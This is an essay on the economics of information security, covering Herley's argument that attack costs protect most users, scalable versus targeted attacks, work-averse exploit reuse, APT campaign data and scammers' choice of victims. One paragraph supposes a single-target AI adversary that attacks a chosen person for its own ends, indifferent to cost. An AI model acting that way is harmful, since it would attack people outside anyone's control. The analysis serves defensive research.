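# The economics of information security and the attacker who must make a profit

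## Why most people are not hacked

The economics of information security studies computer attackers and defenders as people with budgets. Researchers ask what an attack costs and what it earns, who pays when a defence fails, and whether the person who could have prevented the failure had any reason to. Much of their work addresses why few internet users come to serious harm in any given year, even though almost all of them leave openings that a competent attacker could exploit.

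People have grown more aware of standard security advice but less inclined to follow it, according to the National Cybersecurity Alliance's *Cybercrime Victimization Climbs to Record High 44% Over Five-Year Period* (2026), which is based on answers from more than 25,000 adults. In 2025, 53% of respondents regularly used multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides the password. The share who always installed software updates had fallen from 44% to 31% in four years, and only 22% consistently made backups. In CybSafe's *Oh, Behave! The Annual Cybersecurity Attitudes and Behaviors Report 2026–2027* (2026), 21% of respondents knew how to create strong passwords but did not do it.

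*Crime in England and Wales* (Office for National Statistics, 2026) estimated, from interviews with a sample of people aged 16 and over, that there were 817,000 incidents of computer misuse (hacking and malicious software) in the year to June 2026. That is one incident for every 60 people in a population of about 49 million. The number of incidents was 23% higher than a year earlier but 54% lower than in the year to March 2017. Fraud was more common, at 4.5 million incidents, or one for every 11 people, though this includes bogus callers and goods that never arrived as well as stolen card details. Most losses were small. *Fraud and computer misuse in England and Wales* (ONS, 2026), which covers the year to March 2025, found that among frauds in which the victim lost money, 70% of losses were below £250 and 1% were £10,000 or more, and 70% of the victims got all their money back. There were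 three million such frauds, so 30,000 people, or roughly one in every 1,600, lost £10,000 or more.

The National Cybersecurity Alliance reported that 44% of respondents had lost money or data through cybercrime, but it gave no time period and counted compromised data as a loss. Businesses are hit more often than households. The ONS cites the Cyber Security Breaches Survey, in which 19% of businesses had been the victim of at least one cybercrime in the past year. Mild harm is therefore common, but serious harm is still far rarer than the opportunities for it. *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* (2010), by the Microsoft researcher Cormac Herley, starts from that gap.

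### Alice and Mallory

A threat model describes who might attack a system and how. The traditional model has one defender and one determined attacker, whom Herley's *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale* calls Alice and Mallory, names borrowed from cryptography. Mallory has Q different attacks. If Q is finite and Alice knows every attack, which is a generous assumption, she can keep herself safe by blocking all Q. If Mallory keeps trying attacks until one succeeds or he has tried them all, she must block all Q, because he will find any she has left open. Alice is then only as secure as her weakest point, so blocking Q − 1 attacks protects her no better than blocking none.

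In *Security Economics* (2012), the Cambridge computer scientist Ross Anderson connected this outlook with the internet's early years, when only academics used the network. Since there were no attacks to study, researchers thought about everything that could possibly go wrong. The standard attacker they assumed, called "Dolev-Yao", could intercept and modify every message.

The reasoning is sound for one attacker and one defender, and Anderson had already put numbers to it in *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001). He imagined a large product such as Windows 2000 with a million bugs, each of which turns up on average once in a billion hours of testing. Paddy, who wants to break into an army computer, can spare 1,000 hours a year, and so finds about one bug a year (1,000,000 × 1,000 ÷ 1,000,000,000). Brian, who has to keep him out, has 10 million hours of testing. He finds about 10,000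 bugs in the year, and the chance that Paddy's bug is among them is about 1%. (Anderson printed 100,000 bugs and 10%, which would take ten times as much testing, but the conclusion is the same.) Even if only one bug in a hundred matters for security, Paddy needs just a hundred volunteers, and their combined effort is still a hundredth of Brian's. On this argument, a patient attacker can break into almost any large system, so a lack of technical means cannot explain the low rate of serious harm.

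Herley begins his objection to the traditional model by asking how Mallory came to meet Alice. About two billion people used the internet when he wrote, so giving each of them a separate Mallory would take two billion Mallorys. If there were two million, about a third the number of software developers, users would still outnumber them 1,000 to 1. The online population has since reached six billion, according to ITU's *Year in review 2025*, so the same two million attackers would now have 3,000 users each.

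Persistence also takes time. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned in *Common cyber attacks* (2016) that the groundwork for an attack on a chosen organisation could take months. If each victim took three months, two million attackers would attack eight million victims a year, less than half a per cent of Herley's two billion.

Blocking every attack is sufficient to keep any user safe, but it is necessary only for users whom a determined attacker has singled out. The chance that Alice comes to harm is the chance that somebody attacks her multiplied by the chance that the attack works. The traditional model assumes that Alice is certain to be attacked. For any attack that takes real effort per victim, most people's chance of being attacked is close to zero, however likely the attack would be to work. Herley wrote in *Security, Cybercrime, and Scale*, the journal version of his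 paper, that most assets escape "not because they are impregnable but because they are not targeted".

The traditional model is inaccurate, and it is also useless as advice to a whole population. If only a complete defence works, a user who cannot take every precaution may as well take none. The model also gives no way to rank threats. Calling keylogging (recording what a person types) a bigger threat than shoulder surfing (watching the screen from behind) suggests dealing with keylogging first, but under the model a user must stop both. In practice, the list of attacks is also endless. Alice cannot block an attack that nobody has thought of yet, so under this model her position is hopeless whatever she does.

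Herley concedes that nobody really believes people must defend against every attack. The same textbook that warns readers to expect an intruder to use any available means also recommends protecting things "to a degree consistent with their value". He complains that the textbook thereby takes back its first piece of advice without explaining which attacks a person may ignore, or on what grounds. The complaint seems fair, because people can't apply a rule to defend against everything except where that would be excessive unless they know what counts as excessive.

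Herley's own answer is based on costs. In *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011), he and Dinei Florêncio give the example of people whose dog's name gives access to their bank account. An attacker who knew the name could occasionally get in, so an analyst looking at one such account sees a fatal weakness. But finding out the names of a million users' dogs would cost far more than the information is worth. An attacker who targets many people has to earn enough to cover the failed attempts too, so a trick that looks easy against one person can bankrupt anyone who tries it on everybody.

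### How the field began

Herley was writing for a field then about ten years old, usually traced to Anderson's 2001 paper. Anderson argued that insecurity is "at least as much due to perverse incentives", contrary to the common view that better access controls, cryptography and firewalls would solve the problem. He expected trouble wherever the party who could protect a system was not the party who would suffer if it failed.

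Anderson developed the argument in conversation with the economist Hal Varian. He recalls that they met for dinner in May 2000 and then talked in Varian's car for about an hour. About 17 people heard Anderson present the paper at a security conference in December 2001, though a larger audience had heard it in Banff that October. In June 2002 he and Varian held the first Workshop on the Economics of Information Security (WEIS) in Berkeley, and they tracked down people who had written isolated earlier articles to invite them.

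By then criminals had followed the academics online, so researchers had real crime to measure. Anderson writes that it was too expensive to assume an all-powerful opponent everywhere, so they began to collect data on what criminals actually did and to plan defences around that. Herley's argument about Alice and Mallory is part of this shift from studying possible attacks to studying profitable ones.

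WEIS scheduled its 25th annual meeting for June 2026, again in Berkeley, and its *Call for Papers* covers topics from cyber-insurance to models of ransomware and underground markets. Anderson's once contrary view has become a textbook one. The guide to security economics in the Cyber Security Body of Knowledge (CyBOK), a reference work for the profession, attributes the root cause of insecurity to economics more often than one might expect from a technical handbook.

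The field took from economics the idea of an externality, a cost of someone's action that falls on other people. Anderson illustrated it with an example from Varian. In early 2000, attackers took over large numbers of computers and used them to flood well-known websites with traffic. Varian observed that a computer owner might happily spend $100 on software to protect his own machine but would be unlikely to spend even $1 to stop it from being used to attack Amazon or Microsoft.

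### Kinds of attacker

An opportunistic attacker takes whichever victims are cheapest to exploit and leaves those who resist. The typical method is what the NCSC calls an un-targeted attack, aimed at as many devices, services or users as possible, whoever they are. A targeted attacker has picked a particular person or organisation, out of a specific interest or because somebody has paid for the job. Good defences do not make such an attacker switch to an easier victim, though they may make the attack too expensive to finish.

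NIST, the US standards agency, defines an *advanced persistent threat* as an adversary with great expertise and resources that pursues its objectives repeatedly over a long period, adapts to the defender's resistance and is determined to keep going. Mallory, the attacker in the traditional model, is assumed to be persistent.

In the economic account, criminals are rationally bounded, meaning that they limit what they do by weighing costs against gains. The phrase is easily confused with "bounded rationality", which the economist Herbert Simon coined for a different idea. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* explains that Simon wanted to replace the perfectly rational agent of economic theory with one that has only the information and computing power of real organisms. A burglar who fails to notice an open window shows bounded rationality. A burglar who notices it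 but walks on because he reckons the house holds nothing worth the climb is rationally bounded, and may be reasoning perfectly well. More intelligence would help the first burglar, but it would give the second a reason to climb only if it also made the climb easier or the contents worth more.

Herley divides cybercrime into financial and non-financial attacks and confines his argument to the financial kind. He accepts that the traditional model remains "appropriate in high-assurance settings", and he leaves it to later research to work out which targets are most at risk from attackers with other aims. The NCSC's list of motives includes personal kudos, political protest and diplomatic advantage for the attacker's country, and a disgruntled employee may want revenge.

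Herley acknowledged that, even for attackers who want money, the need to make a profit is a restraint only while attacks cost something and the prize is finite. If an attack were free, or the asset infinitely valuable, the traditional model would apply in full and Alice could not neglect any defence. Herley thought that neither condition ever held exactly, and that cost was the main limit on what attackers did.

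He had human criminals in mind, who need an income and have limited time. A hypothetical single-target AI adversary would instead act against one particular target for its own ends and keep trying. It might cost so little to run that months of preparation would not deter it. It would not be after money, so the difficulty of turning a stolen password into cash would not matter. It would also want Alice specifically, so the existence of billions of easier victims would not protect her. How much of the economic explanation for her safety would still hold?

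## Attacks that scale and attacks that do not

A financially motivated attacker can carry on only while the average attempt brings in more than it costs. Herley writes this condition as E{G} − C > 0, where G is the gain from an attempt, E{G} is the average gain over all attempts, including failures, and C is the cost of an attempt. An attacker who takes $1,000 from one person in every hundred has an average gain of $10, so he loses money if each attempt costs $11. The cost includes the break-in, the search for people worth attacking, and monetisation, which means turning access to an account, machine or file into money the attacker can keep.

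Herley argues against treating the cost of cybercrime as too small to matter, as people often do because computers do much of the work. If an attack were free, he argues, criminals would aim it at everyone all the time, and there would be far more spam than there is. Equipment and preparation cost money even if a script does the rest. He also sees no reason to expect a script that finds dozens of victims in one day to find dozens more every day after. These arguments show that the cost is above zero, but not that it is large. An attack that costs a thousandth of a cent per person can be worth running even if it earns very little per person.

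### How costs grow with the number of victims

A scalable attack is one whose total cost grows much more slowly than the number of people attacked. If C(N) is the cost of attacking N people, then C(2N) ≪ 2·C(N), so attacking twice as many people adds little to the cost. In a non-scalable attack, every target takes effort, and the cost is proportional to the number of people attacked: C(N) ∝ N.

Suppose an attacker pays a fixed sum F to set up an attack and then c for each person attacked, so that attacking N people costs C(N) = F + cN. If F is $1,000 and c is a thousandth of a cent, attacking a million people costs $1,010 and attacking two million costs $1,020. If c is $50 instead, attacking a million people costs about $50 million and attacking two million costs about $100 million. The fixed sum hardly matters in the second case, and the cost per person can't fall below $50 however many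 people are attacked.

Ordinary phishing, in which a criminal sends the same fake message from a bank or shop to millions of addresses, is scalable. So are worms, which are programs that copy themselves from machine to machine, and web pages that infect visitors' browsers. Spear-phishing is non-scalable, because the attacker writes to a particular person using facts about that person. Guessing a password from the name of the user's pet is also non-scalable, since the attacker must first find out the name. So is reading a screen from close by, because getting near a million people takes far more work than getting near one. Some frauds start out scalable and then become non-scalable. The "Nigerian prince" letter goes out to millions, but the swindler has to spend hours persuading anyone who answers.

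People see scalable attacks every day, but Herley counts them as a minority of attack types because few attacks require no effort per target. Whether an attack scales depends on the tools available. A criminal who reads through social media pages looking for pets' names spends time on every name. A program that could do the same reading would make the attack scalable.

Criminals have reason to prefer attacks that scale. Threatpost's *The Economics of Targeted Attacks* (2010) reports that Herley told the WEIS audience that when rewards rise in line with the number of targets and costs rise more slowly, "you attack everyone as often as possible". But nobody can write to millions of people unnoticed, so defenders learn of the attack and start to block it, and other criminals copy it.

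### What a tailored attack must earn

Suppose an attack costs c per target and succeeds against a share Y of targets, and the attacker keeps an average of V from each success. The average gain per target is Y × V, which must be more than c for the attack to make a profit. The break-even value per victim is therefore c ÷ Y.

If each attempt costs $50 and one in ten succeeds, the attacker needs $500 from each victim to break even, because each success has to cover the cost of ten attempts. If one in a hundred succeeds, he needs $5,000. These amounts don't depend on how many people he attacks, so an attacker who loses money on the average target cannot make up for it by attacking more of them.

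*The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* uses the same quantities to compare two attackers with equal budgets. Carl runs scalable attacks, and Klara works on each target individually. Herley's figures for Carl come from a real spam campaign, in which 350 million emails brought in $2,800. If the campaign only broke even, each email cost $0.000008. Klara spends an hour on each person. Herley prices that hour at the minimum wage, so she can reach 386 people for $2,800, while Carl reaches about 900,000 times as many.

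To match his income, Klara has to succeed more often, or take more from each victim, or both. Writing her quantities with the subscript n (non-scalable) and his with s (scalable), she needs

(Yₙ ÷ Yₛ) × (Vₙ ÷ Vₛ) ≥ Nₛ ÷ Nₙ.

Klara's advantage in success rate multiplied by her advantage in value per victim must be at least as large as Carl's advantage in the number of people he reaches. If Carl reaches 10,000 times as many people and Klara's victims are worth 1,000 times as much, she has to succeed ten times as often.

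Suppose first that Klara's victims are worth no more than Carl's. Herley cites a success rate of eight in 100 million for pharmaceutical spam, so 350 million emails yield 28 buyers, worth $100 each. Klara spends an hour on each target, at a cost of $7.25, so at $100 a victim she breaks even if 7.25% of her targets pay. That may be possible, and Herley concedes that success rates as low as Carl's leave her some hope. He also cites an experiment in which 16% of generic phishing emails succeeded, against 72% of targeted ones. But a successful email does not guarantee that Klara can steal any money, and to break even she must take $100 that she can keep from about one target in fourteen.

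Herley expects Klara's position to get worse over time. Carl's methods flood the market with stolen passwords and hijacked machines, and the price of both falls. Carl can respond by sending more messages, but Klara's work still takes an hour per person, so she earns less for the same work.

Personalizing his emails would not help Carl much either, unless software could do it. If it multiplied his success rate by 4.5, as in the phishing experiment, each email would bring in an extra $0.000028, so he could afford to spend less than three thousandths of a cent on tailoring each one.

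Klara does better to look for victims who are worth more. If a success is worth $10,000, she breaks even when one target in about 1,400 pays. To find such victims, she needs value to be concentrated, so that some targets are worth far more than average, and visible, so that she can identify them before spending her hour. If either condition failed, she could do no better than pick targets at random.

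Wealth is very concentrated, which helps a targeted attacker in one respect. Herley's paper notes that fewer than 2% of people in the United States have more than the average wealth. Fame and other kinds of attention follow a similar pattern. But this concentration also protects nearly everybody. A targeted attacker has to extract more than the average to compete with Carl, so spending time on the other 98% puts her at a disadvantage, however poor their defences are.

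Wealth is only a rough guide to what a criminal can take, and Florêncio and Herley point out that targeting Bill Gates or Warren Buffett is no sure way to earn more. The 98% figure therefore illustrates how concentration works, but does not measure the share of people who are safe from tailored attacks.

### Why a crowd is harder to rob than one person

Klara's difficulties explain why tailored attacks are scarce, but many mass attacks that look easy are also scarce. In *Where Do All the Attacks Go?*, Florêncio and Herley explain this by the kind of defence a mass attacker faces, using terms that Hal Varian had applied to system reliability. Alice's defence against Mallory is weakest-link, meaning that the outcome depends on her least protected point. In a sum-of-efforts defence, everybody's precautions add up.

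An attacker who wants one person's money faces a weakest-link defence. He chooses the available attack with the highest chance of working on her relative to its cost.

An attacker who tries one method on N people has a different sum to do. His expected profit is

U = (1 − p) × Σ PᵢGᵢ − C(N).

Here Pᵢ is the chance that person i succumbs, which falls as that person takes more care, and Gᵢ is the attacker's gain if they do. Σ adds up these products for everyone he attacks. The term p is the chance that someone else, such as a bank's fraud department, stops the theft afterwards. Every careful person lowers the total. If the total falls below C(N), the attack loses money, and criminals abandon it even though it would work on some people.

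A mass attacker cannot keep his low cost per person if he targets people one at a time. He may be able to send spam to 350 million people for $100, but attacking one person alone would cost far more than one 350-millionth of that.

In their example, a bank customer has $100 in an account and uses her dog's name as the password. Somebody who knows this can easily take the $100. But suppose that 1% of customers use their dog's name, that a program can find the dog's name for 1% of people, and that it can find the bank username for 1%. The attack works only where all three are true, which is one case in a million (1% × 1% × 1%), so an attacker who tries a million people gets into one account.

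The attacker is unlikely to be the only one trying this. A dog's name either opens an account or does not, so everyone who runs the same attack gets into the same accounts. If 100 attackers have the idea, they share the $100, and each can expect $1 from a search through a million people. That is a millionth of a dollar per attempt, eight orders of magnitude less than the $100 the attacker expected per attempt in the easy case.

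The three 1% figures are assumptions, and the result is sensitive to them. If each were 10%, one person in a thousand would be open to the attack. A search through a million people would reach a thousand accounts holding $100,000 in total, and each of the 100 attackers could expect $1,000. A program might well do the search for less than that. The example shows that a trick can lose money even if it always works on some people, but it does not show that this trick must lose money.

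By the same reasoning, a careless person can become safer without doing anything. Florêncio and Herley imagine that every internet user but one adopts strong passwords, while the last one keeps "abcdefg". Guessing passwords no longer pays, so criminals stop trying, even against the careless user. Everyone could even be careless and still be safe, provided that they were careless in different ways. Common bad habits are more dangerous than rare ones that are just as weak. The ten most popular passwords in a collection leaked from the company RockYou opened about 2% of the accounts, 20,000 times the assumed rate for the dog's name.

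Jens Grossklags and colleagues had described a "weakest-target" game, in which the attacker always compromises whoever has the least protection and leaves the others alone. Attacks in this game cost nothing, so the attacker always has a reason to hit the easiest victim. Florêncio and Herley include the cost of attacking, and in their model the easiest victims escape when there are too few of them to cover that cost.

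Criminals may also ignore a workable attack because they have a better one. Researchers found a way to make a shop's card terminal accept a stolen European bank card without the correct PIN. Florêncio and Herley saw little reason for thieves to use it, because European shops also accepted American cards, which had no PIN.

Like Herley's account, this model leaves out attackers with aims other than money. An attacker targeting only Alice could exploit her weakest link, and other people's precautions would not protect her.

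### How few flaws criminals use

The theory can be tested against what attackers do. A vulnerability is a flaw in software that lets an outsider do something the owner has not allowed. If criminals have to cover their costs, their attacks should cluster on the few vulnerabilities that pay best. The traditional threat model assumes that criminals use every vulnerability, which would spread attacks across all the known ones.

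*The Work‐Averse Cyberattacker Model* (Allodi, Massacci and Williams, 2021) cites studies which found that attacks in the wild used about 100 of the 50,000 vulnerabilities in public databases, or 0.2%. The figure is more than a decade old and covers only attacks that sensors detected. Antivirus companies notice an attack on a hundred thousand home computers far more readily than an attack on one firm, so the 0.2% describes mass attacks.

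The tools that criminals sell to one another also rely on few exploits. An exploit kit is a ready-made package that tries several exploits on each visitor to a web page. Such kits drive millions of attacks, but *Towards Realistic Threat Modeling* (2018) reports that each contained five to ten exploits at most, and later only three or four. Attackers reused the same exploits for almost two years before replacing them on a large scale. Attacks on all other vulnerabilities were several orders of magnitude rarer.

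In *Economic Factors of Vulnerability Trade and Exploitation*, Allodi (2017) explains that most vulnerabilities are of no economic interest to an attacker because exploiting one more may only reach machines he can already reach. Allodi also found that sellers on a criminal market were getting faster at releasing exploits for newly published vulnerabilities, so defenders can have less time to respond even when attackers are selective about which vulnerabilities they exploit.

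Allodi and Massacci (2015), in *The Work-Averse Attacker Model*, turned this idea into a theory, and the 2021 paper with Williams developed it. A work-averse attacker does not write a new exploit while the old one still brings in enough. In the model, an attacker has a set of exploits V that works on a fraction θ of N machines. Owners install repairs at a rate λ, so after time t the number of machines still open to him is N·θ·e^(−λt). An exploit for a further vulnerability v costs a large sum at the start, C(v|V), while keeping an old exploit going costs almost nothing. The best time to introduce the new one is

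T* = (1/δ) × log[ C(v|V)/r − (δ/(λ + δ)) × Δθ × N ].

In this formula, r is the revenue from one machine, δ is the rate at which the attacker discounts future income, and Δθ is the extra fraction of machines that the new exploit would open. C(v|V)/r is the number of machines it would take to pay for the exploit. The attacker waits longer when the exploit is more expensive, and less when each machine brings in more revenue or the exploit opens more new machines. A second vulnerability in the same version of a program opens no new machines, so Δθ is zero. Allodi and colleagues therefore predicted that mass attackers would use only one exploit for each version.

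The team tested the model on data from the security company Symantec, which had recorded attacks on more than a million computers for up to three years each. They matched the attacks to the vulnerabilities they used, then compared pairs of attacks on the same machine at different times. Both attacks might use the same vulnerability, or they might use different vulnerabilities in different versions of a program, which would mean that the attacker had paid for a new exploit to reach new machines. Under the model, a work-averse attacker should almost never pay for a new exploit against the same version.

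Repeated use of the same vulnerability was the most common pattern in every type of software. Even when two attacks were 1,000 days apart, both used the same exploit in about 20% of cases. For browser plug-ins, the other two patterns followed the predicted order. In office software, the team found no move to a new vulnerability. For servers, the results were mixed, and the differences were small enough to be due to chance.

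In Internet Explorer, attackers had used different vulnerabilities in the same version more often than in different versions, the opposite of what the theory predicted. The team traced this to a single pair of vulnerabilities in Internet Explorer 7. The published exploit for one was essentially the exploit for the other, rearranged and with new variable names, so the second had taken almost no work to write. Without that pair, the order was as predicted. The exception supports the claim that the work of writing a new exploit was holding attackers back, since they did use a second exploit when it required almost none.

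The statistical evidence is weaker than the patterns suggest. Once the team allowed for differences between users, every effect in their regression had the predicted direction, but the ordinary version of the regression explained at most 13% of the variation in the number of machines attacked. The long delays could also have other causes. Perhaps few people can write reliable exploits, and they are short of time. The team replies that many sellers compete on underground markets, which would be surprising if skill were so scarce. Criminals may instead struggle to find suppliers for all the parts of an attack, which would also be an economic limit, though a different one from the cost of writing an exploit.

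An earlier study, *The Impact of Immediate Disclosure on Attack Diffusion and Volume* (Ransbotham and Mitra, 2013), also found this pattern in different data: security alerts at about 960 firms, covering 333 vulnerabilities from 2006 and 2007. Attackers were slower to exploit vulnerabilities that needed complex methods, and exploited them less. When someone published a vulnerability immediately, attackers tried slightly more firms but made about 3.6% fewer attempts. Ransbotham and Mitra suggest that attackers searched widely and gave up on a firm once they found countermeasures, as an opportunistic attacker would.

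In the model, this restraint depends on the cost of a new exploit. Allodi and colleagues note that as this cost approaches zero relative to revenue, the work-averse attacker becomes the all-powerful attacker of the traditional threat model.

### Attackers who do not need a profit

Mass criminals might be frugal only because they are after money. The best check is to study advanced persistent threats, which are groups that pick their targets and often work for states. Di Tizio, Armellini and Massacci (2022), in *Software Updates Strategies*, built a database of 86 of these groups and 352 of their campaigns between 2008 and 2020. Two researchers independently read more than 500 technical reports, and a third settled their disagreements.

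In 190 of the 352 campaigns, the reports mentioned no software vulnerability. The attackers mostly relied on spear-phishing, which was also the main method in the other 162. Of those 162 campaigns, 119 used only vulnerabilities that were already public at the time of the attack. The other 43, or 12% of all campaigns, used at least one vulnerability that had not yet appeared in the public database. About 35% of the groups used vulnerabilities that other groups also used.

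One of the reports describes an email sent to a Taiwanese government ministry in August 2014. The attackers had chosen an important target and written to it directly, but the Word document they attached exploited a vulnerability catalogued in 2012.

These groups may have had better exploits in reserve, but they had little need of them because large organisations are slow to update their software. The paper cites research in which firms took more than 200 days to bring 90% of their machines up to date. When an attacker uses a secret flaw, the defender might discover it and close it, so even a patient and well-funded attacker has reason to use a known flaw where one will work.

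Such attackers are frugal, but they are not easy to stop. Di Tizio and colleagues calculated how many campaigns could have succeeded against an organisation that used five common programs, including Microsoft Office and Adobe's Flash Player, depending on how quickly it installed updates. An organisation that installed every update immediately would still have been open to 22% of the relevant campaigns. A month's delay raised this to between 58% and 67%, and seven months' delay to between 85% and 88%. These percentages are the chances of compromise for an organisation already under attack, and they do not measure how likely it is to be attacked.

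The evidence probably makes the groups look more frugal than they are, because the database contains only campaigns that somebody detected and described in public. A group that used a secret flaw and left no trace would be missing. The study also assumes that a campaign, once begun, continued until 2020, which raises the number of attacks that a slow organisation appears to face. When reports named different vulnerabilities for the same date, the study credits a single campaign with all of them, and it therefore treats the chances of compromise as upper limits.

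The need to make a profit does not explain whom state-linked groups attack, but cost still helps explain how. They put effort into choosing and approaching the target, and save effort by breaking in with old methods where those will work.

### Whom the theory expects criminals to choose

Criminals who want money do carry out tailored attacks. Herley's claim allows for this, because a tailored attack pays whenever the victim is worth more than the cost per attempt divided by the success rate. He accepts that extra protection is justified if criminals are clearly making money from spear-phishing, or from some category of victim such as small American businesses.

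This reasoning could become circular. If every successful tailored attack counts as proof that the victim was worth attacking, no crime could count against the theory, so it has to identify likely victims beforehand. Herley admits that such judgements will sometimes have to be made after the attack, and he gives priority to attacks with clear evidence of success. Still, the conditions Klara faces yield some predictions.

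An attacker who tailors each attack should prefer victims who would each bring in a large sum and whom she can easily identify from the outside. A firm fits this description better than a household, because it moves larger sums and often publishes what it does and who works there. An employee who can approve the firm's payments is a better target than a richer person whose bank watches every transfer. A firm that would pay a great deal to get its files back is also attractive, which is the basis of ransomware. People with modest savings and nothing unusual about them should see very few tailored attacks, even if they would fall for one.

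The British figures partly fit this, since businesses suffer cybercrime more often than households do. But a business with many employees also receives more untargeted attacks, and any employee may make a mistake. The difference would therefore exist even if criminals never chose their targets, so it does not show whether they do.

The theory also covers victims who are worth little to a thief but a great deal to somebody else. If a jealous partner or a business rival pays $500 for access to one email account, the attacker no longer has to find a target or a way to sell what is inside. If each attempt costs $50 and has a one-in-ten chance of success, the attacker breaks even on a $500 fee paid only on success. The size of the online population does not protect such a victim, and her own weakest point matters again. The hired attacker will still stop when further attempts would cost more than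 the fee.

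## Finding victims and turning access into money

An attacker like Klara, who works on one target at a time, has to choose her targets before she knows which are viable, meaning that they would both succumb to the attack and yield more than it costs. She makes no money from a rich man with a weak password if his bank stops every transfer she tries to make.

In *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?*, Herley (2012) treats an attacker's choice of victims as a classification problem, like a doctor's decision about whom to operate on. The attacker uses whatever she can observe about people, such as where they live and work, to decide whom to attack. If she profits from attacking someone, that person is a true positive. If she gains nothing, the person is a false positive and her effort is wasted.

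### The base-rate condition

The density d is the share of the population that is viable, and T is the share of attacks that must succeed for the attacker to stay in business. The true positive rate, tp, is the share of viable people she attacks. The false positive rate, fp, is the share of non-viable people she attacks.

In a population of N people, dN are viable, and she attacks tp × dN of them. The other (1 − d)N are not viable, and she attacks fp × (1 − d)N of those. Her successes divided by all her attacks must come to at least T:

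(d × tp) ÷ (d × tp + (1 − d) × fp) ≥ T.

Rearranging gives

tp ÷ fp ≥ (T ÷ d) × (1 − d) ÷ (1 − T).

When T and d are both small, (1 − d) ÷ (1 − T) is close to 1, which leaves the condition that Herley derives:

tp ÷ fp ≥ T ÷ d.

If a fraction d of people are viable and a fraction T of attacks must pay, the signs an attacker uses to choose targets must be at least about T/d times as common among viable people as among everyone else. In Herley's example, one person in 10,000 is viable and one attack in 20 must pay, so the signs must be about 0.05 ÷ 0.0001 = 500 times as common among viable people (526 times without the approximation).

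In a population of a million, this would mean 100 viable people and 999,900 others. Suppose 50 of the viable people show the sign she is looking for. Since one attack in 20 must pay, 50 successes allow her 1,000 attacks, so no more than 950 of the others may show the same sign. That is fewer than one in a thousand, so signs such as living in an expensive postcode or working in finance are too common to use.

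Tests this accurate are rare, even where people have worked on them for decades. Herley cites figures for mammograms, which detect about 94% of cancers and raise a false alarm for 6.5% of healthy women, a ratio of 14.5. If Klara had an equally good test for viable victims, she would attack 94 of the 100 and about 65,000 other people, and roughly one attack in 690 would make money.

The same evidence is also worth less as viable people become rarer. Suppose that some combination of signs gives a 90% chance that a person is viable when one person in 100 is. If only one in 100,000 is viable, the same signs give a chance of about 0.9%. (Herley printed 0.09%, using an approximation that breaks down for a chance as high as 90%.)

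### Why most viable victims escape

Klara can nearly always meet the condition by attacking only the people who show the strongest signs. But most of the viable people don't show signs that strong, so she has to leave them alone.

Herley's model gives everyone a score for how promising they look. Viable people score higher on average, but the two groups overlap. He measures the attacker's judgement by the chance that a randomly chosen viable person scores higher than a randomly chosen non-viable one. A coin toss would manage 50%. If G is the net gain from a viable target and C the loss on a non-viable one, she makes the most money by lowering her threshold until

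dtp/dfp = ((1 − d) ÷ d) × (C ÷ G),

where dtp/dfp is the number of percentage points she adds to tp for each point she adds to fp. Below that threshold, the extra false positives cost more than the extra victims bring in. The table shows what share of viable people she would attack if each of them brought in 100 times the cost of a failed attack.

| Viable people in the population | Judgement 90% accurate | 95% accurate | 99% accurate |
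|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 36% | 57% | 83% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 5% | 21% | 59% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.2% | 4% | 32% |

A population of 200 million with one viable person in 100,000 contains 2,000 of them. An attacker whose judgement is 95% accurate would go after about 70, and the other 96% would escape, although every one of them would have repaid the attack a hundredfold. (Herley's text gives the 96% for an attacker who is 90% accurate, but by his own curves such an attacker would reach only about four of the 2,000.)

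These figures are optimistic because they apply to an attacker who has no rivals and knows both the density of victims and her likely gain. Herley calculates that an attacker would earn almost 7,000 times less than she expected if she overestimated the density tenfold and the gain fivefold, and believed her judgement was 99% accurate when it was 90%.

The attacker also needs examples of viable victims to learn how to recognize them, but when they are rare, she can find them only if she already knows how. She can't pool cases with other criminals, as doctors do with each other, without helping her competitors. She also can't simply keep attacking until her results average out. If one attack in 1,000 succeeds, there is a 37% chance that the first 1,000 all fail. At $20 an attack, she would have lost $20,000 without knowing whether she had been unlucky or had chosen an unprofitable kind of attack.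 A criminal with little money therefore needs a higher success rate than she would need just to make a profit on average.

The model can even produce a population in which everyone is a viable target but hardly anyone becomes a victim. Suppose there are 10,000 attacks, each of which would work on a different ten-thousandth of the population, so everyone is open to one. An attacker whose judgement is 90% accurate, and who gains 20 times the cost of a failure from each success, would still do best to attack fewer than 1% of the people open to each attack.

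Nobody has measured the densities or how accurately real criminals judge their targets, so the table only illustrates the argument. Some criminals have better signs to go on than an address. Herley notes that people who have fallen for one advance-fee fraud may be more likely to fall for a follow-up that offers to recover their money, and a list of such people would have a far higher density than the general public. As C approaches zero, the best threshold falls until the attacker goes after everyone, as spammers do. The argument does not apply to an attacker who already wants one particular person.

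### The Nigerian scammer

Scammers who email strangers about a trapped fortune often claim to be in Nigeria, even though the country is so closely associated with the fraud that Google was suggesting "Nigerian Scam" to people who typed in its name. Herley found that 51% of the emails on a website that catalogues these scams mentioned Nigeria as the source of the money, and a further 34% mentioned another West African country. Scammers invent the fortune and the corrupt officials, so they could just as easily invent a location that people don't associate with the fraud.

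Herley explains that the letter serves as the scammer's classifier. Sending it costs almost nothing, but dealing with the people who answer is expensive. The false positives are people who reply for a while and then back out. A ridiculous letter puts off nearly all of them at the start, so the people who answer are mostly those who might pay.

Suppose that each correspondence costs $50 of the scammer's time and each victim pays $2,000. A believable letter draws 1,000 replies, and ten people eventually pay. The scammer takes in $20,000 but spends $50,000, so he loses $30,000. An absurd letter draws only 50 replies, and five people pay. He takes in $10,000 and spends $2,500, so he makes $7,500. People who answer scammers only to waste their time add to the replies that earn nothing, and each false reply costs the scammer as much as a real one.

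The explanation fits the model, but Herley offers no evidence that absurd letters earn more. Cognition and Culture's *Why do scammers persist in saying they are from Nigeria?* raises this objection and suggests another reason why so many letters mention Nigeria. Beginners may send most of them because they cannot afford the foreign arrangements that a different story would need, while a few experienced criminals do better with less familiar stories. Herley had already argued that a collection point outside Nigeria is no great obstacle when the sum is large enough. That is plausible for a scammer with contacts abroad, but less so for a beginner. Deciding between the two accounts would require records of what different letters earned, which scammers have no reason to publish.

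### A stolen password is not yet money

A thief who finds a viable victim and breaks in still has to turn the access into money he can keep. Banks can reverse most transfers between accounts once somebody reports a fraud. A thief who sends the money to his own account will probably lose it, and the bank will be able to trace him.

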